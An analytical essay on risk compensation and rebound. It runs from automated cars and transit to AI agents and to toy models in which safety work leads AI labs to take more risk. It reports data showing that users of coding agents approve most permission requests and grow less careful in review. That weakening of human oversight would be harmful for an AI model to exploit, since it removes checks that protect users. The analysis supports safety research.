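# When making an AI agent safer entrenches a riskier overall system

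## How can a safer part leave a whole system riskier?

An automated car, which drives itself for all or part of a journey, may well be safer per kilometre than a car driven by a human. But a city that adopts automated cars can end up with more driving and less public transit. Far fewer passengers die per kilometre on buses and trains than in cars, so the city's safety gain would then be smaller than the gain per kilometre suggests, and in an extreme case more people would die than before. Less obviously, the city could become safer than it was but stay with cars when a good transit network would have saved more lives.

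Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) warned early, in a research brief for MIT, that drivers freed from the effort of driving might cover many more miles, and that passengers might leave transit for "comfortable autonomous bubbles". In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that driverless taxis that were only as safe as ordinary cars would make travel more dangerous by drawing passengers off transit. They add that losing those passengers could then erode transit's funding and increase deaths across all modes of travel.

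A similar question arises for AI agents. An AI agent here means an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and takes actions with limited supervision, such as creating files or acting on websites. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in nearly the same way. Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make an AI system do what its developers, its users or society intend. If alignment work makes agents safer, people may use them more or lose interest in building AI some other way. Cars are an easier case to start with because governments have counted deaths on roads and railways for decades.

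### Risk per use and amount of use

Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, writes the expected number of people hurt in traffic as a product of three terms: exposure (how much people travel), accidents per unit of exposure, and injuries per accident. European guidance on evaluating automated driving, Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety*, uses the same three. For present purposes the last two can merge into one quantity, the per-use risk, meaning the expected harm for each unit of use, such as deaths per billion passenger-kilometres. Exposure is the amount of use over which people run that risk. Adding up over every mode of travel gives:

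**Total harm = sum over modes of (per-use risk × exposure)**

This is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever the causes are. It does not imply that the two terms move independently, and Nilsson points out that heavier traffic can itself change the risk per kilometre. He also says the effect of safety measures on the amount of traffic is "seldom investigated or presented", even though a safer car's effect on total deaths depends on it.

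American roads show how much exposure can matter. According to data in *Comparing the Fatality Risks in United States Transportation Across Modes* (Savage, 2013), deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles fell from 3.35 in 1975 to 1.46 in 2005. Yet 44,525 people died in 1975 and 43,510 in 2005, because the miles driven had more than doubled. At the 1975 mileage, the 2005 rate would have meant about 19,400 deaths. These figures don't show that safer roads caused the extra driving. The US population also grew by more than a third over the same period.

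More recently, deaths rose while the risk per mile hardly changed. In 2010 the rate was 1.11 and 32,788 people died. *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, put the 2025 rate at 1.10 and the deaths at 36,640. Nearly 4,000 more people died in 2025 than in 2010 because Americans drove more.

### An invented town

Take a town where people travel 8 billion passenger-kilometres a year by car, at 5 deaths per billion, and 2 billion by transit, at 0.5 deaths per billion. Car travel kills 40 people a year and transit kills 1. Now suppose that automation halves the risk of car travel, or that the town expands its transit, or both.

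| Situation | Car travel (billion km) | Car deaths per billion km | Transit travel (billion km) | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8 | 5 | 2 | 41 |
| Safer cars, same behaviour | 8 | 2.5 | 2 | 21 |
| Safer cars, more driving, less transit | 11 | 2.5 | 1 | 28 |
| More transit, cars as they are today | 4 | 5 | 6 | 23 |
| More transit and safer cars | 4 | 2.5 | 6 | 13 |

The tenfold gap between car and transit is invented but plausible. Savage's figures for 2000 to 2009 are 7.28 passenger deaths per billion passenger-miles in cars and light trucks, 0.24 on urban rail and 0.11 on buses, which makes the car thirty to sixty-odd times as deadly. The gap is much narrower in USAFacts' newer figures, published in *Is flying safer than driving?*, where the rate for cars in 2023 is about six times the 2024 rate for transit buses and about three times the rate for transit trains. Both sources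 count only passengers, but a full count for a town would include pedestrians and cyclists killed by cars and buses.

If nobody changed their habits, the safer car would save 20 lives a year. In the third row it saves only 13, because car travel grows by 3 billion kilometres. Two billion of those kilometres are new travel, which adds 5 deaths. The other billion shifted from transit, where the risk is 0.5 deaths per billion kilometres, to cars, where it is 2.5, which adds 2 more.

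### Losing some of the gain, losing all of it, or missing a better one

Rebound is the share of an expected safety gain that is lost because people change their behaviour in response to it. In the town, it is 7 out of 20, or 35 per cent. The term comes from energy economics, where a driver who buys a more efficient car and then drives further saves less fuel than engineers predicted. All of the town's rebound comes from increased exposure. Rebound could also come from the per-use risk, if people who felt safer took more chances and the rate stayed above 2.5.

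Backfire is rebound above 100 per cent, which means total harm ends up higher than before the improvement. With transit at 1 billion kilometres, backfire would require more than 16.2 billion by car, over twice today's figure. Small improvements are much easier to cancel out than large ones. As a rough rule that ignores other modes, use must grow by only 11 per cent to cancel a 10 per cent cut in per-use risk, but it must double to cancel a 50 per cent cut and grow tenfold to cancel a 90 per cent cut.

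For cars, this makes backfire look unlikely whenever the safety gain is large. David Zipper, a journalist who writes about transport, is right when he says in Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* that enough extra driving would mean more crashes even if every self-driven mile were safer. But it would have to be a great deal of extra driving. A research review that Nordqvist (2026), in *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*, describes puts the average estimate at 5.95 per cent more vehicle-miles with automated cars. Growth of that size would cost the invented town only about 6 per cent of its expected gain, if transit kept its passengers. (The town's own growth in car travel, from 8 to 11 billion, is nearly 40 per cent, large enough to make the mechanism easy to see.)

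Entrenchment, by contrast, occurs when an improvement makes a better alternative system less likely to be adopted, whether or not total harm falls compared with today. Say the town council was about to expand transit but shelved the plan because the new cars seemed good enough. Deaths still fall from 41 to 28, with no backfire and a moderate rebound of 35 per cent, but the transit plan would have reduced them to 23.

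Rebound can change which system is safer. If behaviour stays the same, safer cars result in 21 deaths and the transit plan in 23. But if transit use falls to 1 billion kilometres, safer cars result in more deaths than the transit plan once car travel exceeds 9 billion kilometres, which is well below the level at which backfire occurs.

The gap between 28 and 23 counts as entrenchment only if the safer car made the transit plan less likely. If the council was never going to find the money, the town has still missed a better system, but not because of the car. Rebound and backfire do not require this causal claim. They concern how people use the thing that has improved, and a researcher can at least try to count the extra trips. Evidence of entrenchment has to show why a transit network was never built.

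Even if the safer car does entrench the existing system, the town may still be better off with it. Let *p* be the chance that the council builds up transit if cars stay as they are, and *q* the chance if cars become safer. Entrenchment means that *q* is lower than *p*. Using the table, expected deaths are 41 − 18*p* without the safer car and 28 − 15*q* with it. If the safer car reduces *q* to zero, it does net harm only when *p* was above 13/18, or about 72 per cent. If *q* is at least one in three, the safer car does no net harm, whatever the value of *p*. These thresholds depend on the town's numbers. In general, a large and certain safety gain justifies slightly reducing the chance of a better system, but it may not justify wrecking a plan that was nearly sure to go ahead.

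### Compared with what?

Much of the disagreement over automated cars is about the baseline, the situation you compare an outcome with. The town with safer cars and more driving has 28 deaths. That is 13 fewer than today's 41, 5 more than the 23 under the transit plan, and 15 more than the 13 the town could reach by doing both. The first comparison shows whether the townspeople are safer than they were. The second is relevant to whether the safer car did harm, but only if the transit plan would have gone ahead without it. The third shows how far the town has fallen short of what it could have had.

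That last baseline is easy to misuse as an argument against the safer car. The gap between 28 and 13 deaths is a reason to build transit. The safer car lowers deaths whatever the council decides, from 41 to 28 without the new transit and from 23 to 13 with it. In this town, the car can do net harm only by changing the council's decision.

Driverless taxis have prompted disputes of this kind. Anthony Perez, a policy manager at Waymo, told Streetsblog NYC that the company compares its record with that of the average driver in the cities where it operates, and that it wants to draw people out of their own cars. That comparison is right for passengers who would otherwise have driven, but not for those who would have taken the subway. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, objects to using human drivers as the standard at all, calling "safer than humans"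 better than nothing but still unlivable. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute goes further and treats less driving, and the transit that makes it possible, as safety measures in their own right. Koopman and Widen note that even the comparison with human drivers is hard to make on equal terms.

There are two arguments in the car's favour. First, the town with 28 deaths has 12 billion kilometres of travel, compared with 10 billion under the transit plan, so both have about 2.3 deaths per billion kilometres. People presumably make the extra journeys because they value them, and some of the travellers may be people who cannot drive at all today. Second, the whole argument against the car depends on transit staying safer than the improved car. A 90 per cent cut in the death rate of the town's cars would make them as safe as its transit, and replacing transit with cars would then no longer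 increase the risk of death per kilometre. Waymo reports 92 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers have, though that figure measures crashes rather than deaths.

### The same question for AI agents

For AI agents, the per-use risk might be incidents per million tasks, and the exposure the number of tasks people hand over. There is good reason to expect the two to be linked. Bengio and colleagues call concerns about reliability and security leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents, and conclude that progress on them is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. Both groups rightly present this as an argument for safety work, but it also means that successful safety work will probably raise exposure. That matters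 most where a single mistake can do serious harm. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that large-scale use of tools for high-stakes, irreversible actions amplifies the risk.

The rule about doubling is less reassuring for agents than it was for cars. By Savage's figures, Americans took until 1999 to double the miles they drove in 1975. The use of agents can grow much faster, and the Singapore document describes a sharp increase in deployment in 2025 alone. Only growth caused by safety gains counts as rebound, and most of the growth surely has other causes, such as agents becoming more capable. Still, a doubling is plausible for agents, though it would be far-fetched for a city's car travel.

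The counterpart of the transit plan would be a different way of building and using AI. It might involve systems with less autonomy; *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that safety concerns grow as people cede more control to the agent. It might also involve strict outside controls on what any AI system can reach, however well it behaves. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox*, an essay by an engineer, gives a small example of how alignment work could get in the way of such controls. Developers see a chatbot refuse to write malicious code and take it as permission to skip security controls. The mechanism is plausible, but the essay offers no data on how often developers do this. There are also no figures like Savage's for AI yet, comparing the harm per task of an autonomous agent with that of a more restricted system doing the same work.

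## Do people use up safety gains by taking more risk?

In the invented town, people lost part of the safety gain by driving further. People can also lose some of a gain through risk compensation, which means they take less care or attempt more dangerous things because they feel safer. Researchers have debated the size of this effect since the 1970s, mostly for cars, and some early data now exists on people who use AI agents.

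### Peltzman's case for complete offset

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have safety features including seat belts for every occupant, an energy-absorbing steering column, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without such features.

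The economist Sam Peltzman objected that these studies ignored how drivers respond to safety rules. In *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975), he used data from before the rules to estimate how the death rate varied with income, drinking, speed and other factors. He then used those estimates to predict deaths for the years after the rules took effect, and compared the predictions with actual deaths. The two were close enough for him to call the offsets "virtually complete", which means a rebound of about 100 per cent. The rules saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased.

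Peltzman thought it was sensible for drivers to go faster in safer cars, because a crash was less likely to kill them. But a padded instrument panel protects only the people in the car, and pedestrians are exposed to the extra speed too.

But if the model projects too few deaths for a world without the rules, the rules will look useless. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, reported errors in the data and found that the model predicted death rates poorly even for the years before regulation. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model on richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find some, but the engineering effects of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. A later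 attempt, *Buckle up or slow down?* (1993), produced imprecise estimates. National death statistics seem poorly suited to measuring the offset, and studies that observe drivers more directly are more useful.

### Belts, brakes and racing cars

Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, puts such studies on a single scale:

**Actual safety change = (1 + *f*) × expected safety change**

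The expected change is what engineers predict if nobody behaves differently, and *f* measures how people respond. When *f* is 0, the full predicted gain occurs. When it is −0.35, the rebound is 35 per cent, as in the invented town. At −1 the rebound cancels the gain, and below −1 the safety measure has backfired. A positive *f* means people became more careful.

Evans puts *f* close to zero for seat-belt laws, between −0.1 and 0.2, because deaths fell by about as much as the belts' performance in crashes predicted. Lund and Zador (1984) compared two Canadian provinces, Newfoundland, where a new law raised belt use from 16 to 77 per cent, and Nova Scotia, which had no law and little change in belt use. They measured speeds, following distances, left turns and stopping at amber lights. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundlanders slowed down on expressways.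 Cohen and Einav (2003) studied belt use and deaths across the American states. They found that belt laws saved fewer lives than the government had estimated, but found no significant sign that belts encouraged careless driving.

Better brakes are different, because drivers can use them to drive faster. A German researcher had predicted that anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 per cent if every car had them. Evans describes a later trial in Munich, in which Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes. Some types of crash became rarer and others more common, but the total did not change. Drivers with anti-lock brakes apparently took less care on snow and ice. The brakes probably still reduced harm, because the extra crashes were milder than the ones they prevented.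 *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, which looks at individual drivers, also provides evidence that drivers partly offset the safety gains from air bags and anti-lock brakes.

Evans and Herman measured more exactly how much of a safety gain drivers use up. They asked drivers waiting at a junction on a private road to judge the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. When their own car was more powerful, drivers accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. The extra power saved them 0.50 seconds, so they used up about three-quarters of the gain.

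Some of the strongest evidence that people offset safety gains comes from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer, and Pope and Tollison (2010) found more accidents after the sport made head and neck restraints compulsory. This response is unsurprising in racing, where an aggressive move can win a place and fear of injury is one of the few reasons to hold back. A commuter has much less to gain from driving aggressively.

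Safety measures do seem to backfire occasionally. Evans cites a five-year study of 400 painted pedestrian crossings and 400 unpainted ones, in which vehicles hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the others. More people used the painted crossings, but the risk per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans suspects that the paint made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers any more careful. But the painted crossings weren't chosen at random, so they may already have been more dangerous.

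### Is there a fixed level of risk?

In 1982, Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, made the much stronger claim that people adjust their behavior to keep their risk at a target level. Under this theory, called risk homeostasis, each person's target depends on what they expect to gain and lose by taking chances. When a road or a car becomes safer, people take more chances until the risk they perceive is back at the target. If Wilde is right, seat belts and better brakes cannot reduce harm for long, and a lasting reduction requires people to want less risk.

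Wilde's favourite example was Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths fell sharply, then returned to their earlier trend within about two years. Drivers clearly reacted to a danger they could perceive. But they may have been nervous about an unfamiliar rule and relaxed once they got used to it, without having a target level of risk.

Most other evidence goes against him. The seat-belt results make a full return to the old risk unlikely, and American road deaths per head fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012. Kahane (2015), in a report for NHTSA, estimated that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Kahane's method starts from the deaths that occurred and calculates how many more there would have been without the equipment, so it would miss any extra crashes that bolder driving caused. A defender of homeostasis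 can reply that people's target level of risk fell too, but that reply would fit any outcome unless someone measures the target separately.

These responses are hard to measure. As in Sweden, a response can take months or years to settle, so a study's result may depend on when it stops. Safety measures also often coincide with other changes. The US imposed a nationwide speed limit of 55 miles per hour in 1974 amid so many other disruptions that Evans declines to attribute the fall in deaths on other roads to the limit. People who buy a safer product may also differ from those who don't. German insurers found higher crash rates among cars with anti-lock brakes, possibly because riskier drivers chose them. The Munich trial is valuable because random assignment removes that problem.

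### Do users of AI agents check less?

People using an AI agent could take more risk by reading less of its work, approving its actions without looking at them, or giving it more dangerous tasks. Most of the evidence is about programmers, whose agents typically ask permission before running a command or changing a file.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes usage data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Yet the experienced users also interrupted it more, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong. That is plausible, though some of the rise in sessions without manual approval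 may just be people getting round to changing a default setting. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew smoothly, without the jumps at new model releases that you would expect if users were reacting directly to each improvement in the agent.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in public software projects. Over 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4 per cent in their latest tenth, and comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, mainly because of the drop in comments. I'm not sure that drop is strong evidence, since better code also needs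 fewer comments, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the agents' code had improved.

Telling justified trust from overreliance requires seeing what people do when the AI is wrong, which an approval rate doesn't show. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 items on which the AI had low confidence. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but brought no significant gain where it was wrong. Participants who saw the model's wrong answers adopted them more than half the time. Overreliance also depends partly on how a system presents its work. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a fact-checking assistant did better by showing people only the evidence and search results, without its verdict. Accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the assistant's judgment was correct, and did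 not fall where it was wrong.

People may also rely on AI more without feeling any safer. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants' confidence in checking complex problems fell from 65.0 to 59.1 per cent over three waves of the study, while their use of AI rose. This combination is worrying, but it isn't risk compensation in the usual sense, where people take more risk because they feel safer.

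### Fatigue, safeguards and the undo button

People can also stop checking because they are tired of being asked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. The company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, although the agent had not become any safer. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful.

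Users are more careful about plans, rejecting 39 per cent of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. This shortcut is reasonable as long as the agent sticks to the plan.

Anthropic's remedy, auto mode, is an automated check that lets safe commands through and blocks risky ones. It stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers had faced, letting through 116 where the testers had let through 910. Users would have to encounter nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the safeguard left them worse off. Anthropic says that users of auto mode on its business plans submit about 25 per cent more code changes. If dangerous commands rose by the same 25 per cent, the rebound would use up only about 4 per cent of the safety gain.

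That calculation is rough, because longer unsupervised tasks may be more dangerous than short ones and the figures come from a company's tests of its own product. Willison (2026), a programmer commenting on the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that approval fatigue is real but wants more independent confirmation that auto mode resists deliberate attacks. Still, when human checking is this weak, a decent safeguard can help a lot even if it makes people check less.

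*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found no sign that safeguards had made them reckless. Of those surveyed, 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to review their actions less. None of 110 comparisons showed a significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards, so there was also no sign that developers balanced greater autonomy with more protection. The data are self-reports from a single point in time and can't establish cause either way.

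The ability to undo an agent's mistakes might invite carelessness too. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) worry mostly about developers. Constant requests for confirmation annoy users, so if mistakes are easy to reverse, a developer may let the agent guess more often at what the user wants. Bhatia and Neuman present this as a hypothesis and have not measured it. The effect would matter most where people trust an undo function that does not fully work. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a real restoration requires the earlier state, the authority to bring it back, a tested way of doing so and protection for any later work. Even then, some effects outside the system cannot be undone.

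No study here randomly gave some users a safer agent, as the Munich trial did with brakes, so the size of the offset for agents is unknown. On the roads, people often offset part of a safety gain by taking more risk, but rarely all of it, and they offset more when danger had been holding them back. The offset for agents may therefore be closer to that for racing cars than for seat belts. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy, 66 per cent of the answers mentioned reliability, and 59 per cent mentioned being able to limit, observe or reverse what the agent does. These are stated intentions, and acting on them could be justified, but they suggest that fear of mistakes is a large part of why developers don't grant more autonomy.

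## When would safety work lead a developer to take more risk overall?

People who use AI agents can give up part of a safety gain by checking the agents less. A developer can do something similar by building a more capable system, or releasing it more widely, than it would otherwise have dared. The stakes are then larger because the developer's decision also puts at risk people who never chose to use the system.

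*Notes on risk compensation*, a 2024 post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, suggests that safety work may already have led developers to take more risk overall. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, makes models more reliable, so it may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. The post has no data on this, but it offers a simple theoretical model in which a rational developer responds to safety work by accepting a higher chance of catastrophe than before.

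### A lab that decides how far to go

First, people outside the lab do an amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is or how widely it deploys it. The AI either causes an existential catastrophe or does no harm at all. The probability of survival is

**P = exp(−C/S)**

Survival is certain when C is 0 and becomes less likely as C grows. For any given C above 0, more safety work makes survival more likely.

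The lab's payoff is 0 after a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, where k is the value it places on life without the AI. It therefore chooses C to maximise

**Expected payoff = (C + k) × exp(−C/S)**

A little more capability raises the payoff from surviving at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k), and lowers the chance of surviving at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab stops where the two rates are equal, which gives

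**C = S − k and P = exp(k/S − 1), when S is greater than k**

If S is no greater than k, the lab leaves C at 0, because the risk from even a little capability outweighs its benefit.

The effect of safety work depends on k. Usually k is positive, meaning that people at the lab would rather live without the AI than die because of it. Suppose k is 1. When S is 1, the lab does nothing and survival is certain. When S is 2, the lab chooses a C of 1 and the chance of survival falls to 0.61. When S is 4, it chooses a C of 3 and the chance falls to 0.47. If the lab had kept C at 1, increasing S from 2 to 4 would have raised the chance of survival from 0.61 to 0.78. The rebound is nearly 180 per cent, so the extra safety work has backfired.

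When k is 0, the probability of survival stays at 0.37 no matter how much safety work people do. Safety work improves it only if k is negative, which means the lab considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe.

The post explains this by comparing safety work, which lets a lab gain capability with less added risk, to a subsidy. If a government pays for better carrot farming and carrots become cheaper, people will probably eat more carrots, but they may eat fewer potatoes if one vegetable can replace the other. For the lab, capability is the carrots and survival is the potatoes. Doubling S lets the lab double its capability at the same risk, and a lab with k at 0 does so. A lab with a positive k takes more risk because it wants to double C + k, which requires more than doubling C. In the example, C triples from 1 to 3.

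### Why the effect can reverse

So far, the lab can gain without limit from more capability. Now suppose C cannot go above 3, because nothing beyond that is possible or worth paying for. Once S passes 4, the lab cannot use up further safety gains by adding capability. Survival rises to 0.69 when S is 8 and to 0.90 when S is 30. Survival therefore first falls and then rises as safety work increases.

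Aeroplanes may have followed a path like this. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes in total. Early safety improvements made flying common enough that many people died in crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines would have gained only slightly cheaper tickets and a few minutes by flying recklessly. The example counts total crashes in the early period but crashes per flight in the later one.

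Heroin is the post's example of a product that is still on the downward part of the curve. It is apparently more enjoyable than alcohol, but far fewer people use it, presumably because it is so dangerous. It is also illegal, largely for the same reason. If someone made heroin exactly as safe as alcohol, it might eventually become more popular than alcohol is now, and so kill more people. This is only a thought experiment, but it shows that we should expect backfire where danger keeps people from most of the benefit they could otherwise have. The same condition would explain why racing drivers offset more of their safety gains than commuters do.

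### Who is worse off?

The lab's own expected payoff rises throughout. This must happen if the lab judges the risk correctly, because it could always keep C where it was and have better odds. If it chooses more capability instead, it must prefer that, and anyone who shared its values and beliefs would agree, even as the chance of survival fell.

The fall in survival is a loss only to people who value the outcomes differently from the lab. The last column of this table is for an invented public that also has a k of 1 but gains only a quarter as much as the lab from each unit of capability.

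| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C, at most 3) | Chance of survival | Lab's expected payoff | Public's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 1.20 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.90 | 3.62 | 1.58 |

The public is worse off than at the start until S reaches about 5.4. After that it is better off, although survival is still less likely than when the lab was doing nothing.

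In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) consider a single AI system that would be very profitable to deploy. If it is badly aligned, even a selfish developer will keep it back, because a disaster would cost the developer more than it could hope to earn. If it is very well aligned, deployment is mostly safe. In between is a range they call the "dangerous valley", where the system may be safe enough for the developer to profit from deploying it but too dangerous for everyone else. Alignment work that moves a system into this range but not past it does harm.

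The valley exists because the developer bears only part of the harm from a disaster. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so a developer's own losses do not reflect the full harm to society. The AI researcher David Krueger, whom Guest and colleagues thank for his help with the idea, calls the valley the "ditch of danger" in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. He imagines earning a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths. The person earning the money takes on only a one-in-a-million added risk of dying, which many people would accept for far less money.

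Guest and colleagues point out that regulators and the public can also lead a system into the valley if they relax once it seems safe enough. The decision to start or continue training a model can have its own valley, since a capable enough model may be dangerous before anyone releases it. Most of their remedies target the decision to deploy. For example, governments could license risky models, or developers could guard their models against theft so that fewer people can deploy them. They still expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall, provided institutions deal with such problems.

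### Is fear of disaster holding developers back?

In this model, safety work can backfire only if fear of a catastrophe is keeping the developer well below the capability it would otherwise choose. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that this was true of any AI developer, and thought it might never be. If developers are already going as fast as they can, safety work cannot make them bolder. The post's author mostly agreed about the situation at the time, but thought there was a good chance it would change once developers could build systems that promised enormous benefits and carried large risks.

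There are signs that AI companies are becoming more open to slowing down. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In September, Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and the heads of several other companies supported him.

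These statements make the commenter's objection weaker than it was in 2024. But they don't show how much capability developers are forgoing, and safety work can only undo restraint that developers already exercise. A company that would slow down if its rivals did may be giving up very little today.

A reckless developer doesn't respond to safety work by taking more risk, but that doesn't make it safer. In the model, a lab that ignored the risk and set C to 3 when S was 2 would have a 0.22 chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 0.61 for a lab that weighed the risk. Safety work helps the reckless lab more because there is much more danger to remove.

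Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a different kind of developer, one that will give up only a limited amount of its AI's usefulness for safety. If that limit stays the same however dangerous the AI is, a better safety technique simply provides more safety for the same loss of usefulness. Redwood also warns that real developers do not always choose safety measures by weighing safety against usefulness in this way.

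### What if the lab misjudges the risk?

Suppose the lab always overestimates the amount of safety work by a factor of two. With k at 1, it now chooses C = 2S − 1. Raising S from 0.5 to 1 leads it to raise capability from 0 to 1, and the chance of survival falls from 1 to 0.37. The lab's true expected payoff also falls, from 1 to 0.74. More safety work can therefore leave a developer that overestimates its safety worse off by its own standards, even if its interests match the public's.

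Another commenter thought such differences in belief were the main issue. Many safety researchers also expect huge benefits from safe AI, the commenter argued, so their values may be hard to tell apart from a lab's. The author expected clearer differences in values, for instance between people who care mostly about the next few decades and people who care about the very long run, but accepted that beliefs could well matter more. If they do, some safety research has a second benefit. The commenter who doubted that developers were holding back noted that much technical work helps people reach a shared understanding of the risks, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer will proceed alone.

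A lab that has already settled on its next system cannot immediately take more risk in response to new safety work, so survival is more likely for a while. The delay also makes risk compensation hard to detect, as it does on the roads. If a lab's plans haven't changed a month after a new safety technique appears, that is only weak evidence that it won't take more risk later.

### Which kind of safety work backfires?

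A third commenter objected that some useful AI clearly poses no threat of catastrophe, so risk should not start rising with the first unit of capability. The author replied that C can start from the top of that safe range. The result also doesn't require risk to climb steeply at first. In one of the author's examples, survival is 1 − C²/S, so the first steps beyond the safe range add almost no risk. With k at 0, the lab then chooses a survival chance of two-thirds whatever S is. With k at 1, safety work still backfires, though more mildly than before, with survival falling from 0.89 when S is 1 to 0.80 when S is 5 and 0.75 when S is 16.

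The result changes if safety work extends the safe range itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a toy model by Carlsmith in which safety research advances a "safety range" while other research advances the frontier of capability. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is no risk until C exceeds S, and the chance of survival beyond that point is exp(−(C − S)/4). A lab with k = 1 will choose C = 3 whether S is 1, 2 or 3, so its chance of survival rises from 0.61 to 0.78 to 1 as S increases, with no rebound. The extra safety work doesn't make the next step beyond the safe range any less dangerous, so the lab has no new reason to take it.

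Safety work is therefore most likely to backfire when it makes the most dangerous options more attractive. *Notes on risk compensation* recommends looking for work that makes a moderately capable system the lab would deploy anyway much safer, without doing the same for a more capable system the lab has been afraid to deploy. The paper acknowledges that there are also good reasons to work on the most capable systems. An outside limit on capability would also help by stopping the lab from offsetting the safety gain with more capability.

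### What do rivals change?

A lab weighs extra capability against extra risk, and if it has rivals, it also has to consider what happens if it falls behind. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore such a race. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with them, gives an example in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. A breakthrough makes it cheap to align many AI systems, and every company learns how to use it. Each company could then offer the same performance at lower risk, or more performance at the old risk. Competition may push them all to choose more performance until the safety gain is gone.

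In this model, too, the safety gain remains if companies have already reached the point where improving performance further is prohibitively expensive. A small safety breakthrough may achieve nothing, while a larger one that brings companies to that point makes everyone safer. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may do the most good when companies care little about safety.

Modeling Cooperation is less concerned about backfire than the EA Forum post is. It says that a safety improvement can raise total risk in the race model only under restrictive assumptions, which are highly unlikely to hold in practice. One of those assumptions is that the improvement works at every level of performance. The formula exp(−C/S) makes that assumption, which is a good reason not to treat the 0.61 and 0.47 as forecasts.

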